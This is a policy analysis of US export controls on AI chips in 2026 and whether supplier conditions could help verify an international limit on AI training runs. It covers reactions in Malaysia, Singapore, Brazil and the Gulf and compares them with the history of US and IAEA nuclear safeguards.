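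SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese AI companies may train more of their models in China and use foreign data centers to run the finished ones. A training run that moves from Johor, Malaysia, to Inner Mongolia becomes much harder for the United States to see. The Malaysian data center at least has an American supplier and an operator with something to lose, and the government there wants good relations with Washington.

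The share of the world's computing power that supplier conditions could reach is at most

1 − a − b − c

where a is the share inside the United States, b is the share in other countries where buyers need no license, and c is the share in China on domestic or smuggled chips. If a were 60 percent, b 15 percent and c 10 percent, the conditions could reach 15 percent. Those numbers are only an example, but a would have to be small for the answer to look good, and American policy is to keep as much AI computing as possible in the United States. Exemptions for American companies abroad would reduce the remainder further.

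### Keeping chips from a rival and checking a shared limit

BIS presented the November rule as closing a way around existing restrictions. In January, it said the conditions on H200 sales were partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Both rules protect an American lead, whereas an AI agreement would have to check whether every party, including the one in the lead, was keeping to a shared limit.

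Suppose the agreement limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia without a license and completes a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, while an American company in Texas completes one of 10²⁷. BIS would treat the Chinese run as a serious breach, even though the agreement would allow it. The American run would be ten times the agreement's limit, but BIS's export conditions would not cover it.

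The two aims also require different records. To keep chips from China, BIS mainly needs to know who owns a data center and who its customers are. To check a training limit, a verifier needs to know how much computing went into training each model, whoever the customer is. Harbor Compute could satisfy BIS by showing that all its customers were French, even if one of them had trained a model far above the limit.

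BIS also benefits from secrecy, because smugglers who know which shipments it watches can use others. A verifier would have to share at least its conclusions with the other parties, along with enough evidence to make those conclusions believable.

Defenders of the current approach can reasonably reply that a state without enough chips to exceed a limit does not need close inspection, just as inspectors need not search for bombs in a country with no uranium. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong enough export controls could leave the United States with little to verify. But this argument works only if the controls hold, and the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China suggest that they have not. Relying on export controls also leaves China with no way to check whether the United States keeps its side of the bargain.

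### Evidence that one aim serves the other

The February deadline will be an early test of the rule. Chinese companies will either lose much of the large-scale computing they rent abroad or find operators willing to seek licenses. If their total training then falls, the rule will have achieved something that the parties to a treaty might also want. If the training just moves to data centers in China, the rule will have made work harder for both Chinese companies and any future inspector. Researchers could look for signs of either outcome in the computing power that Chinese developers report for new models and in the electricity use of known Chinese sites.

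The license applications could be more useful. An operator that wants to keep a large Chinese customer must persuade BIS that the arrangement is safe. BIS could ask how much computing each training run will use, require a report when the run ends, and check the figures against the operator's logs. That would give the United States its first sizable set of declared Chinese training runs on American chips abroad, and a way to find out how often the declarations were false. If BIS asks only for customers' names and ownership, the licenses will add little to the information it already collects.

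A similar demand on American companies would be a better sign that the government is willing to count American training as well as Chinese. The monthly reports for the five newly restricted countries already concern chips going to American users. BIS could extend them to large training runs in those countries, whatever the company's nationality, though the reports would still not cover training in Texas.

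Washington and Beijing could also compare figures through the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026. Each would bring its own total for the computing power Chinese companies rented abroad in the previous quarter, the United States from license records and China from its companies. Neither would have to name a customer. If the totals repeatedly matched, Beijing would have some reason to think that BIS records were accurate, at least for Chinese companies. It would learn nothing about American training unless Washington also shared a figure for that.

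## Whether buyers accept the conditions

BIS can write rules for a data center in Malaysia, but it needs the Malaysian government's cooperation to inspect one. In November 2026, BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to those that need licenses for advanced AI chips. Two weeks later, on December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). It would not agree to keep out companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to make chips there for their own markets. Anwar expected no trouble over the American terms because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its electronics industry.

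A government may accept the conditions because it thinks the bargain is fair or because it has no other supplier. In the second case it will probably keep looking for a way to avoid them, which is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last decades.

### How much Washington can ask

Suppose American chips are worth B to a country, its best alternative is worth A, and the conditions cost it C in money, lost business and control over its own affairs. The country does better by accepting as long as

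B − C > A

so the most the United States can ask for is B − A. If a data center with American chips is worth $10 billion to the country and one with Chinese chips is worth $7 billion, it will put up with conditions that cost it as much as $3 billion. If Chinese chips improve until the alternative is worth $9 billion, the limit falls to $1 billion.

An honest operator loses fairly little by opening its records to inspectors. Buyers give up more when they drop Chinese partners or pay for data centers in the United States, as the Emiratis agreed to do.

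Owning a data center may also give a government less control than it hoped for. Chavez describes the Gulf deals as a hybrid form of sovereignty. The host government pays for the building and can call it a national asset, while American companies often control the cloud software, the chip supply and the models.

### Saudi Arabia's smaller share

Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, announced a network of data centers with Nvidia in May 2025, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. According to Chavez, the licenses were expected to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require logging, audits and American inspections. The US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain that November, but published no more about the conditions than it did for G42.

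Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The approval covered about 6 percent of that. According to Just Security, Humain received at least some of the chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with large-scale work to start in mid-2027. Fifty of those megawatts are for an American customer that neither company named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across the capacity, that customer would use about 16,000 of them, leaving about 11,000 for everyone else. This is a modest start for Humain, which has said it wants to handle 7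 percent of the world's AI work by 2030.

BIS may find Humain harder to monitor than a data center with an American operator. In October 2025, Chavez expected Humain to own and run the whole system in its Nvidia project, and found no published security agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42. Amazon would run the cloud software in a separate project with Humain, so BIS could at least question an American company there.

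Gulf complaints have mostly been about getting too few chips. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders grew frustrated as promised exports stalled. According to Hancock, Gulf governments' more immediate worry after the November 2026 scandal at Nvidia was that Washington would approve chips more slowly. Inspections seem to have bothered them less, though neither government has published enough of its terms for outsiders to judge what it gave up.

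In July 2026, Washington exempted approved Emirati buyers from export licensing but kept the requirement for Saudi Arabia. Just Security doubts that a rule favoring the UAE this way can last. A Saudi official who had thought the conditions were a fair exchange for American chips would now have reason to think Riyadh had bargained badly.

### From caps to licenses

The AI Diffusion Rule would have tested how many governments would accept American terms, but BIS abandoned it before companies had to comply. Poland, Switzerland and India therefore never had to decide whether to make promises to Washington in return for a higher chip cap. The European Commission objected mainly to the unequal treatment of EU members.

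The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) had also been in the capped group. BIS issued the new rule without advance notice or public comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Singapore's ministries were cautious in their first statement, saying they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). They also pointed out the exemption for American companies. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore have to wait for US government permission that an American competitor in Singapore does not need.

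Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further the same day and offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore. He said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that used Singapore to get around them. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore had already helped with one such check. In June 2025 BIS visited Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the United States suspects of helping China obtain chips, and examined its goods, documents and use of the chips.

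Singapore cooperated about as fully as a host government can, but that did not settle the case. The United States was still investigating Megaspeed in November 2026, and the company denies the allegations. Singapore's cooperation also covers only a small share of the chips sold through it. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to figures from 2025. Most go straight to other countries, whose governments would have to admit the inspectors.

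In return, Singapore wants what it calls "trusted access". Its digital minister met the head of BIS on November 17, and CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two sides will work on keeping American technology available to users in Singapore. Neither side has published any terms.

### Malaysia asks for a list

Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the new rule. He welcomed it as giving investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects but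 was waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially.

As of December 1, Malaysian officials lacked proper records of who was importing the chips. "How do they expect us to enforce", Johari asked parliament, without knowing the importers? AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for a list. He had earlier asked for evidence, including the shipping manifests, that tenants of Malaysian data centers had re-exported chips, because "we cannot simply accuse."

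Johari's request shows that a host government may not receive the information that buyers and exporters give Washington. If the Commerce Department carries out its threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, it could penalize Malaysia for failing to stop shipments that American officials know about but Malaysian officials do not.

Malaysia is partly responsible for this gap because it could require importers to register advanced chips with customs. But a registry started today would miss the chips already in the country, and Washington has records of at least those exported under license.

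Anwar's statement that Malaysia would accept the American terms is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. He described a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States, whereas the November rule mainly concerns chips arriving in Malaysia and who rents them. He compared the condition to a Saudi investor in a Malaysian oil project wanting the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. That comparison suits a factory that an American company owns, but it is harder to apply to a Malaysian company that has paid for its chips in full and still has to answer to BIS about its customers.

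### One supplier or a large treaty

A small state might still prefer an agreement with Washington to a treaty with a hundred members. Its officials would deal with one government and could get chips within months. They could also negotiate terms that suited their country, as in Singapore's talks on trusted access. A treaty would take years, and the largest powers would probably write most of it. If it were as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would also cover much smaller computing centers than BIS usually has.

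The right to inspect other countries may also be of little use to a country with few AI specialists. Malaysia, for example, might learn more about American AI from news reports than from sending two officials to inspect sites in Texas.

Buyers may accept the conditions because they have little bargaining power when they negotiate separately. Suppose 20 countries each buy 5 percent of America's exported chips. If talks with one of them fail, the United States loses at most 5 percent of its foreign chip sales, or nothing if another customer takes the chips, while the country loses its entire American supply. If the 20 negotiated together, they and the United States would have about the same amount to lose. Four of the five newly licensed countries belong to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, whose leaders met in Manila as the rule came out. Anwar nevertheless gave President Trump Malaysia's position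 there, and Singapore held its own talks with BIS.

The UAE could offer a great deal of money and help in a war. Brazil had made no comparable offer when BIS listed it, and it is unclear what Brazil would have to do to get off the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for not explaining why Brazil is listed with four Southeast Asian hubs. The newsletter suspects the reason is a project at the port of Pecém linked to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that the rule is not a general embargo but lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria. He thinks it could affect the federal government's planned supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil is encouraging with its Redata program.

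A country that depends on one supplier may also face demands unrelated to AI, for example over tariffs, which an inspector from an international body would have no reason to raise. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reports that President Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and will probably want some control over how many chips each one gets.

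Some critics in these countries draw a different lesson from their country's weakness. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, blames Brazil for failing to protect itself against vulnerabilities it knew about. A government that agreed might focus on securing a second supplier and give little priority to having a say in an inspection system.

### Where else buyers can go

Brazil had already started adding a second supplier. In August 2026, three months before the new license requirement, its government was expected to spend about 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026) reports that Brazil would use the machines mainly to develop large language models. An AI agreement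 might cover this kind of computing, but BIS would have a say over only the American machine.

The Brazilian government was assessing the effects of the November rule the day after it came out (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026)). By December 3 Serpro, the state-owned technology company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it in the federal government's digital infrastructure. These talks went further than a threat to buy Chinese equipment, but they were not yet a purchase. *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported them 17 days after BIS announced the rule, so the rule may have sped them up, but Brazil had decided to buy from both the US and China before the rule.

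Gulf investors have put some money into Europe. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, recently increased its commitment to a Paris data center whose main customer will be the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets both investments as a way to keep options open outside the American and Chinese systems. American chips ordinarily need no license in France, so a buyer willing to have its data center there could avoid BIS's conditions and still use Nvidia chips.

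The war gives Gulf investors a separate reason to invest abroad. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs outside the computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Together, these lowered the expected returns on an Emirati data center below those on an American one. If Gulf money moves to Paris or Texas, the war may be a better explanation than any supplier condition.

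Renting is probably easiest for companies in the newly licensed countries. American cloud companies there need no license if they report to BIS, so a Brazilian or Thai business could rent their chips without applying for anything. Renting might be the most common response to the November rule, and it would suit Washington well. It would be much less attractive to a government that wanted its own national AI system, because an American company would decide who could use the chips and on what terms.

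### Do heavy conditions help Huawei?

Chip companies have long argued that strict conditions push customers toward China. An industry source dismissed the March 2026 draft rules as "diffusion 2.0" in an interview with Axios. Each new condition raises C in the inequality above, and for some buyers B − C will eventually fall below A.

If a buyer switched to Huawei chips, the United States would lose a means of verification as well as a sale, because BIS couldn't enforce its conditions in a data center full of those chips. Conditions strict enough to reveal every training run in Brazil would be useless if they persuaded Brazil to train on Chinese chips.

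Defenders of the conditions reply that A is still low. The CSIS researchers and David Feith both judged Chinese technology well short of what American companies offer. Anwar's "no other choice" is stronger evidence because he wants to keep Chinese investment. G42, the clearest case of a completed switch, moved away from Huawei.

The reply is convincing for a buyer like G42 that wants to train the most advanced models, but less so for a government that wants to run ordinary public services, for which slower chips may be good enough. Just Security reports some signs that Gulf demand for the most powerful chips is weakening, with most new deals applying existing technology. Chavez warned in 2025 that progress in Chinese chips and cloud services might end the opportunity for American deals before Washington could act.

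Uncertainty about the rules may drive away as many customers as the conditions themselves. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports that the reaction in Malaysia included a plea for clearer guidance and support with licensing. A company can budget for an annual inspection more easily than for rules that change three times in two years. BIS could publish its terms and keep to them, which would reduce the uncertainty without weakening any checks.

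### Which suppliers they choose next

Brazil will provide the first good evidence. If Serpro signs with Huawei and the government also drops the American supercomputer, the industry's warning will look much stronger. If Brazil buys both machines, it will be following a plan it made before the rule. How long BIS takes to license the American machine will also matter, because a year's delay could be enough to make Brazil drop it.

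A better test would compare the five countries with similar ones that do not need licenses. Suppose that over the next two years Huawei's share of new AI chips rises by 10 percentage points in the five countries and by 8 points in the others. The license requirement would account for about 2 points, and the rest would reflect better or cheaper Chinese chips. Researchers would also have to count rented computing, or they would mistake a move to American cloud companies for a fall in demand.

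Nearly everything Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil have reacted to concerns Chinese access to chips, so neither comparison would show whether buyers would accept the checks an AI agreement needs. BIS could test this by offering faster licenses to data centers that agree to report their large training runs, whoever the customer is, and counting how many accept.

Johari's list would be an easy place to start. If Washington shares it, Malaysian officials could check the importers themselves and tell BIS where its records are wrong. If Washington refuses, Malaysia has good reason to build its own registry, and it could then offer to compare records with Singapore, which has the invoices for many of the same chips.

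## What happened when nuclear suppliers did their own inspecting

Governments that bought American nuclear reactors in the 1950s were in roughly the same position as Malaysia and Singapore are with chips today. The United States was the leading seller, and buyers had to admit its inspectors. In December 1953, President Eisenhower had offered to share civilian nuclear technology under his Atoms for Peace program. From 1955 the United States made a separate agreement with each buyer, and in the program's early years it negotiated research reactor agreements with 33 countries. By June 1959, 17 American research reactors were operating abroad and another 16 were under construction, according to a progress report sent to the National Security Council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

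US inspection of its nuclear exports is the closest precedent for hub-and-spoke verification of chips. The United States, the hub in that system, decided to give up the job and began handing inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1963.

### Counting fuel

The inspectors worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency then in charge of nuclear energy. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, the broader agreements that began in 1956 let them go anywhere at any time to account for what the United States had supplied. Their rights also covered whatever a buyer produced with it. If a supplied reactor made plutonium, which can be used in bombs, the agreement covered the plutonium too.

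The AEC planned its inspections every six months, and the US embassy usually told the host government about three weeks ahead. Before leaving, the inspectors compared the country's reports with American records and listed the differences. At the reactor they counted the fuel elements, checked serial numbers and held a portable gamma-ray detector to some of them to confirm they contained enriched uranium. Fuel that has been in a running reactor glows under water, so at some sites the inspectors could check it by looking into the pool. When used fuel went for reprocessing, which separates out the plutonium, chemists analyzed it as a final check.

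This was enough for small research reactors, but power reactors were harder to inspect. The Yankee plant in Massachusetts could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, or about 50 kilograms between half-yearly visits, enough for several bombs. The AEC thought large plants might need unannounced visits or inspectors who stayed on site.

The checks also depended on diplomatic relations. In January 1965 an American inspector accounted for all the nuclear material at Indonesia's small reactor, which had about three kilograms of uranium-235. Three months later Senator Albert Gore, the subcommittee's chairman, mentioned forecasts that the United States and Indonesia would break off relations and asked what would happen to the agreement. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, could say only that "the highest councils in Government" were studying the question.

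### Why Washington gave up the job

The IAEA opened in 1957, and the United States could have sent its nuclear exports through the agency from the start. Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that it made separate deals instead because the agency had no effective inspection system yet and because such deals let the US government choose its partners. Fischer, who worked at the agency for more than 20 years, adds that its first director general, the American Sterling Cole, criticized Washington for undercutting the agency.

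But the AEC had always described its own inspections as temporary. From 1956, before the IAEA existed, the AEC's agreements included a promise to consult about handing the inspections over to an international agency.

Seaborg told Congress in 1965 that the handover mattered because buyers would soon be able to get nuclear materials from many countries, so no single supplier could prevent the spread of weapons. He said a shared system would be more efficient and objective, and might later help with disarmament. The AEC also warned that suppliers might compete by offering weaker checks, which it called "a major threat to the system". There was already some reason to worry in 1959, when the world had more natural uranium than it needed. Lay's report named France as the one major producer outside the Soviet bloc that had not indicated it would join a common policy on safeguards (nuclear inspections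 and accounting).

### Reluctant buyers

In September 1958 Japan offered to put its American-supplied program under IAEA safeguards, and the United States agreed to do so once the agency was ready. Fischer reports that every other American partner at first objected strongly. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a country they distrusted. Chip buyers may have the same objection to an international inspector, even if they resent the American one.

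The United States overcame these objections with the kind of leverage it now has over chip buyers. Its partners still needed American fuel, and many of their agreements were due for renewal. Seaborg said that the AEC would agree only to short extensions while it was trying to persuade a country to accept IAEA inspectors. Israel got a nine-month extension in 1964. The next year, after it accepted the inspectors, the proposed extension was ten years.

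The IAEA also made some concessions to buyers. Israel had reportedly feared that hostile states would embarrass it by proposing inspectors it would have to reject. The agency therefore consulted governments informally before assigning an inspector, and its rules let them refuse one.

The United States also opened some of its own reactors to the IAEA, which had made 23 inspections at five American sites by May 1965, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In one case, an Argentinian inspector arrived at the Yankee plant without warning. The arrangement was voluntary and partly a training exercise, and no other country had yet copied it. Congressman William Bates complained that he would like "a little quid pro quo". Still, the arrangement let American officials tell reluctant buyers that they accepted the same inspectors at home. BIS has no comparable answer if a Malaysian official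 asks who inspects data centers in Texas.

### India, the Soviet Union and Europe

India led the opposition to safeguards within the IAEA. In June 1958 it proposed that the agency delay creating a safeguards division, but lost the vote 17 to 6. The Soviet Union supported India, and its officials called safeguards a spider's web meant to hold back developing countries.

American favoritism probably made Soviet opposition worse. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organization of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. Washington wanted to strengthen Western Europe and bind West Germany into it. Cole protested to President Eisenhower, and the American representative on the IAEA's board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Fischer argues that the Soviet Union had no reason to help build the agency's system because the deal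 left it unable to see into West Germany's nuclear industry. The United States has exempted its own cloud companies and most allies from its chip conditions, and China may similarly conclude that it has no reason to help build a multilateral system for AI verification.

In June 1963 the Soviet Union changed its mind and voted to extend IAEA safeguards to large reactors. Fischer thinks the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear program, though relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis.

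Three months later the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first three-party agreement, which took effect on November 1, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963). It placed two large reactors and 11 smaller facilities under IAEA inspection. By April 1965 the United States had concluded such agreements with 12 countries. By mid-1970 the IAEA's board had approved safeguards agreements covering 78 reactors in 32 countries, some of which were customers of other suppliers.

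The handover also changed who saw the results. A State Department official told Congress that the United States would not receive complete reports on inspections in Israel. The agency would share what was necessary with its board, on which the United States had a seat, and keep the rest confidential. If inspectors found a violation, the board would call on the country to correct it and report it to all members and the UN Security Council. A country that still did not comply could lose the nuclear material, the agency's aid and its rights as a member. Washington would have found it harder to protect an ally by keeping quiet about a violation. Beijing might doubt an American report on a Gulf data center partly because the United States could protect an ally that way if it did its own inspecting.

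### From supplied items to a whole country

Early safeguards, both American and international, applied only to particular items. The agreement with Israel, for example, covered the reactor at Nahal Soreq but not the country's second reactor, in the Negev Desert, where most outside experts believe Israel made plutonium for nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, was meant to close this kind of gap. It required members without nuclear weapons to place all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards, wherever it came from. Each government would keep accounts of its material, and the agency would check them with its own measurements.

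Inspectors divide a country's nuclear plants into areas and calculate for each one

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error, material stuck in pipes or theft. In a 1967 trial at an American reprocessing plant, the agency could not account for just under 0.3 percent of the material.

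The NPT also made the inspectors' job harder, because they had been checking a list of supplied items and now had to worry about what a government had left off its list. Routine inspections covered only declared material at agreed points, a weakness that Iraq later exploited.

The treaty exempted states that already had nuclear weapons from these safeguards. But in December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance. The offer helped persuade industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

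### The Indian test

On May 18, 1974, India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. India had promised both suppliers to use their goods only for peaceful purposes, and it called the device peaceful (*Dateline New Delhi*, Foreign Policy, 1986).

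Canada and the United States had both seen the risk that India would build a nuclear explosive. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says Canada's agreement had only minimal safeguards, and that India insisted on the right to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosions. Canadian officials learned in 1968 that India might be developing a device. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable (Schneider 1974), reports that the United States reminded India in writing in 1970 how it understood the heavy water promise. It also reports that in 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass the loss off as scrap.

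The test still surprised Washington. Burr, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, says this was partly because policymakers gave India's program low priority, so intelligence agencies weren't looking for signs of a test. A month later Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, conceded to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974).

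More frequent inspections might not have helped, because India could use the plutonium openly and say that it was keeping its word. The suppliers had accepted a promise whose main term India understood differently, and they did too little when they learned this. Chip rules leave room for similar arguments, because a Chinese company that promises to use its H200s only for civilian work can still train a very powerful model.

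The IAEA did no better in this case. *IAEA and International Safeguards* notes that the agency inspected other Indian facilities but not the ones that produced this plutonium. The NPT would have covered them if India had joined. A multilateral system can therefore fail in the same way if the country that matters stays outside it.

Canada and the United States responded by tightening their terms and threatening to withhold nuclear supplies from countries that had not ratified the NPT. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified within about two years. The suppliers were now using their exports to bring buyers under IAEA safeguards instead of relying on their own assurances.

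### The UAE's other American agreement

Congress wrote this approach into law in 1978. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that a country without nuclear weapons must normally accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities before the United States will sell it reactors or fuel. The country also needs American consent to pass on what it receives. If it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the goods back.

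The UAE accepted these terms in 2009, in an agreement that lets it buy American nuclear technology. It also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its own territory. American law does not require this promise, which some experts call the "Gold Standard", the same phrase the UAE Embassy uses for the AI partnership. The two arrangements are very different:

| | Nuclear supplies to the UAE | AI chips for approved UAE buyers |
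|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The IAEA | US officials, with no right of entry under the July 2026 rule |
| What the checks cover | All nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever supplied it | At most, chips under US control |
| How long the duties last | Safeguards on supplied items continue in perpetuity | License conditions ended when the license requirement did |
| How the terms are set | Congress has 90 days of session to review an agreement | BIS changed the rule with immediate effect |

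The UAE went on to buy its power reactors from South Korea, as part of a wider change in the market. The United States now accounts for relatively few new reactors, according to *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020). The IAEA still inspects the Korean-built reactors because the UAE's duties under the NPT do not depend on the seller. BIS has no equivalent inspector to rely on if a chip buyer switches to Huawei.

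The United States can waive even conditions written into law for a useful partner. Kerr and Nikitin note that in 2006 Congress exempted nuclear cooperation with India from some of the law's requirements, although India's own nuclear test had led to many of them. That exemption took an act of Congress and a public debate, whereas BIS exempted G42 from licensing by issuing a notice.

### How far the comparison holds

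By mid-1959 the United States had sent 286 kilograms of uranium-235 abroad for peaceful purposes, and an inspector at a research reactor could examine much of the fuel. There are now more than 20 million advanced AI chips, and an inspector at a large data center can check only a sample. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because they have serial numbers and stay in one piece, whereas a reprocessing plant dissolves its fuel and can never measure the result perfectly.

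The lack of physical traces is a bigger problem. Used fuel is radioactive, and analyzing it helps show what happened in the reactor, but a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterward as one used to forecast the weather. An international body that took over BIS's inspections would have the same problem.

Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so permanent duties make less sense for chips and a slow handover would matter more. The AEC's first handover came seven years after its first handover clause. After a similar delay, most of the chips sold under such a clause would be obsolete, so the duties would have to cover a buyer's later purchases too.

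The IAEA's statute, which 81 countries had approved in 1956, allowed it to take over inspections when both parties to a nuclear deal asked. No AI body has anything similar, though researchers have proposed several. The first handover came more than six years before the NPT took effect, so the United States needed a functioning inspectorate but not a finished treaty. Fischer thinks the agency's experience with these early inspections did much to prepare it for the NPT.

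It also helped that the Soviet Union came to want the inspections. The United States and China would need a shared worry of their own, perhaps about what other countries or criminals could do with advanced AI, and it is unclear whether they have one strong enough.

Despite these differences, the nuclear case still shows that a supplier can use its leverage to get buyers to accept someone else's inspectors. The United States did this even with governments that preferred American inspectors, and the inspections continued after it stopped dominating the reactor market. Its success depended on asking while its partners still needed its fuel, not on radiation or how long uranium lasts.

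BIS could copy the AEC's clause from 1956. A chip license would commit both sides to consult about transferring the checks to a suitable international body if one were created. The approved buyers in the UAE are currently subject to few checks that could be transferred. If G42 applies to stay on the approved list in 2027, BIS could ask it to accept reporting, inspections and this clause together.
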